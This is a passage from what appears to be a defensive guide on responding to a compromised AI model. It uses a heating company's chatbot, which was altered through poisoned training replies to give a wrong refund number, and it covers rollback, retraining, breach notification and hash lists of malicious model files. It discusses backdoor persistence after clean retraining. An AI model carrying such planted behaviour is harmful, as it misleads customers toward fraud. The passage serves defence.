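Rolling back is the quickest repair if the company has an earlier version it can trust. That version has to be older than the first sign of the intruder, not just the alert. The engineers should restore the complete signed folder, because older weights may not work properly with a newer tokenizer or chat template. They also need to check that the old model doesn't have a problem the new one was meant to fix.

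The urgency model has no earlier version to restore, and withdrawing it is safer than keeping it in use. A wrong telephone number is unlikely to affect how it sorts e-mails, but the engineers can't be sure that the intruder changed only the fifty replies. The model has since trained on clean data, but in experiments by Souly and colleagues, such training weakened a backdoor only slowly and unevenly. Staff can sort the e-mails for a few days, so withdrawing the model would cause little disruption.

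Retraining is also cheap at this size. If fine-tuning takes ten hours for the reply model and two for the urgency model, on eight processors at $3 an hour each, retraining both costs 8 × $3 × 12 = $288. That is probably less than the company would pay its engineers to investigate whether the old models are safe.

A developer who spent months and millions of dollars on pre-training has a harder choice. The developer may reasonably investigate first and rely on filters in the meantime, but filters can block only faults that someone has already identified.

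The decision also depends on what harm the model could cause. A customer who calls the wrong refund number might lose money to a fraudster. If the altered replies instead told people who smell gas to relight the boiler, the company should switch the chatbot off immediately, even if it has no replacement.

### Telling the people affected

The heating company has to tell customers about two problems. The intruder may have copied the personal details of every customer in the raw records, but the chatbot gave a wrong phone number only to those who asked about refunds. The engineers can identify these customers from the chatbot's logs and should contact them first, because some may not have called the number yet.

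If EU data protection law applies, the company generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach of personal data to report it to the authorities. It also has to tell customers without undue delay if the risk to them is high. It probably won't know the full extent of the breach when it has to do this. Hugging Face's first announcement came three days after it had shut the agents out, and left open whether customers were affected. Announcing a breach before the investigation is finished seems right, because customers can replace a token with incomplete information, and waiting for the final report leaves them exposed.

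A breach may also happen at a supplier. In November 2026 Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, warned its customers about a breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for others. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and that most of the transcripts could not be attributed.

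Removing names from transcripts protects customers if the transcripts leak, but makes it harder to notify them. The heating company could label each conversation it sends to a supplier with a random number and keep the list matching numbers to customers itself. Anyone who stole the transcripts from the supplier would see numbers instead of names, and the company could still work out whom to contact.

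### Warning people who have already downloaded a file

When a model hub disables a malicious repository, it stops new downloads. The copies that people already have keep working, and many of those people will never visit the page again. The hub can e-mail some users who were signed in when they downloaded the files, and some publishers require users to sign in and share an e-mail address before downloading a model. But people can download most public models without an account. For those downloads, the hub may have only a network address, often of a rented server that someone else now uses.

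Even with a perfect list of addresses, a warning would not reach everyone. One engineer may download a model to an internal mirror that serves a hundred computers. Volunteers also copy models to other sites, as happened with one of the malicious GGUF models in November 2026. Hugging Face lets publishers state which base model they started from, so it could also warn the owners of models derived from a bad one, but only if they had filled in that field correctly.

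A hub should also wait to warn users until a person has confirmed the problem, because users who received several false warnings would soon ignore them. Attackers could also imitate the warning e-mails and link to their own model, presented as a repaired version.

A better method would be for hubs to publish a signed list of the hashes of confirmed bad files. Every company could compare the list with its own records each night, so the hub wouldn't need to know who had downloaded what. This would also work for mirrors and anonymous downloads. Loading software could check the list too, and refuse any file on it.

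Companies without good records could still check some of their computers, because Hugging Face's software keeps a local cache of downloaded files, with timestamps and details of their repositories (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026). An engineer who empties this cache to free space or protect data should first record the names, revisions and hashes of its files.

A list of hashes would miss converted and quantized copies. If the heating company quantizes a downloaded model to 4 bits and deletes the original, nothing on its disk will match the list. The company will find out that its model is affected only if someone recorded the hash of the original.
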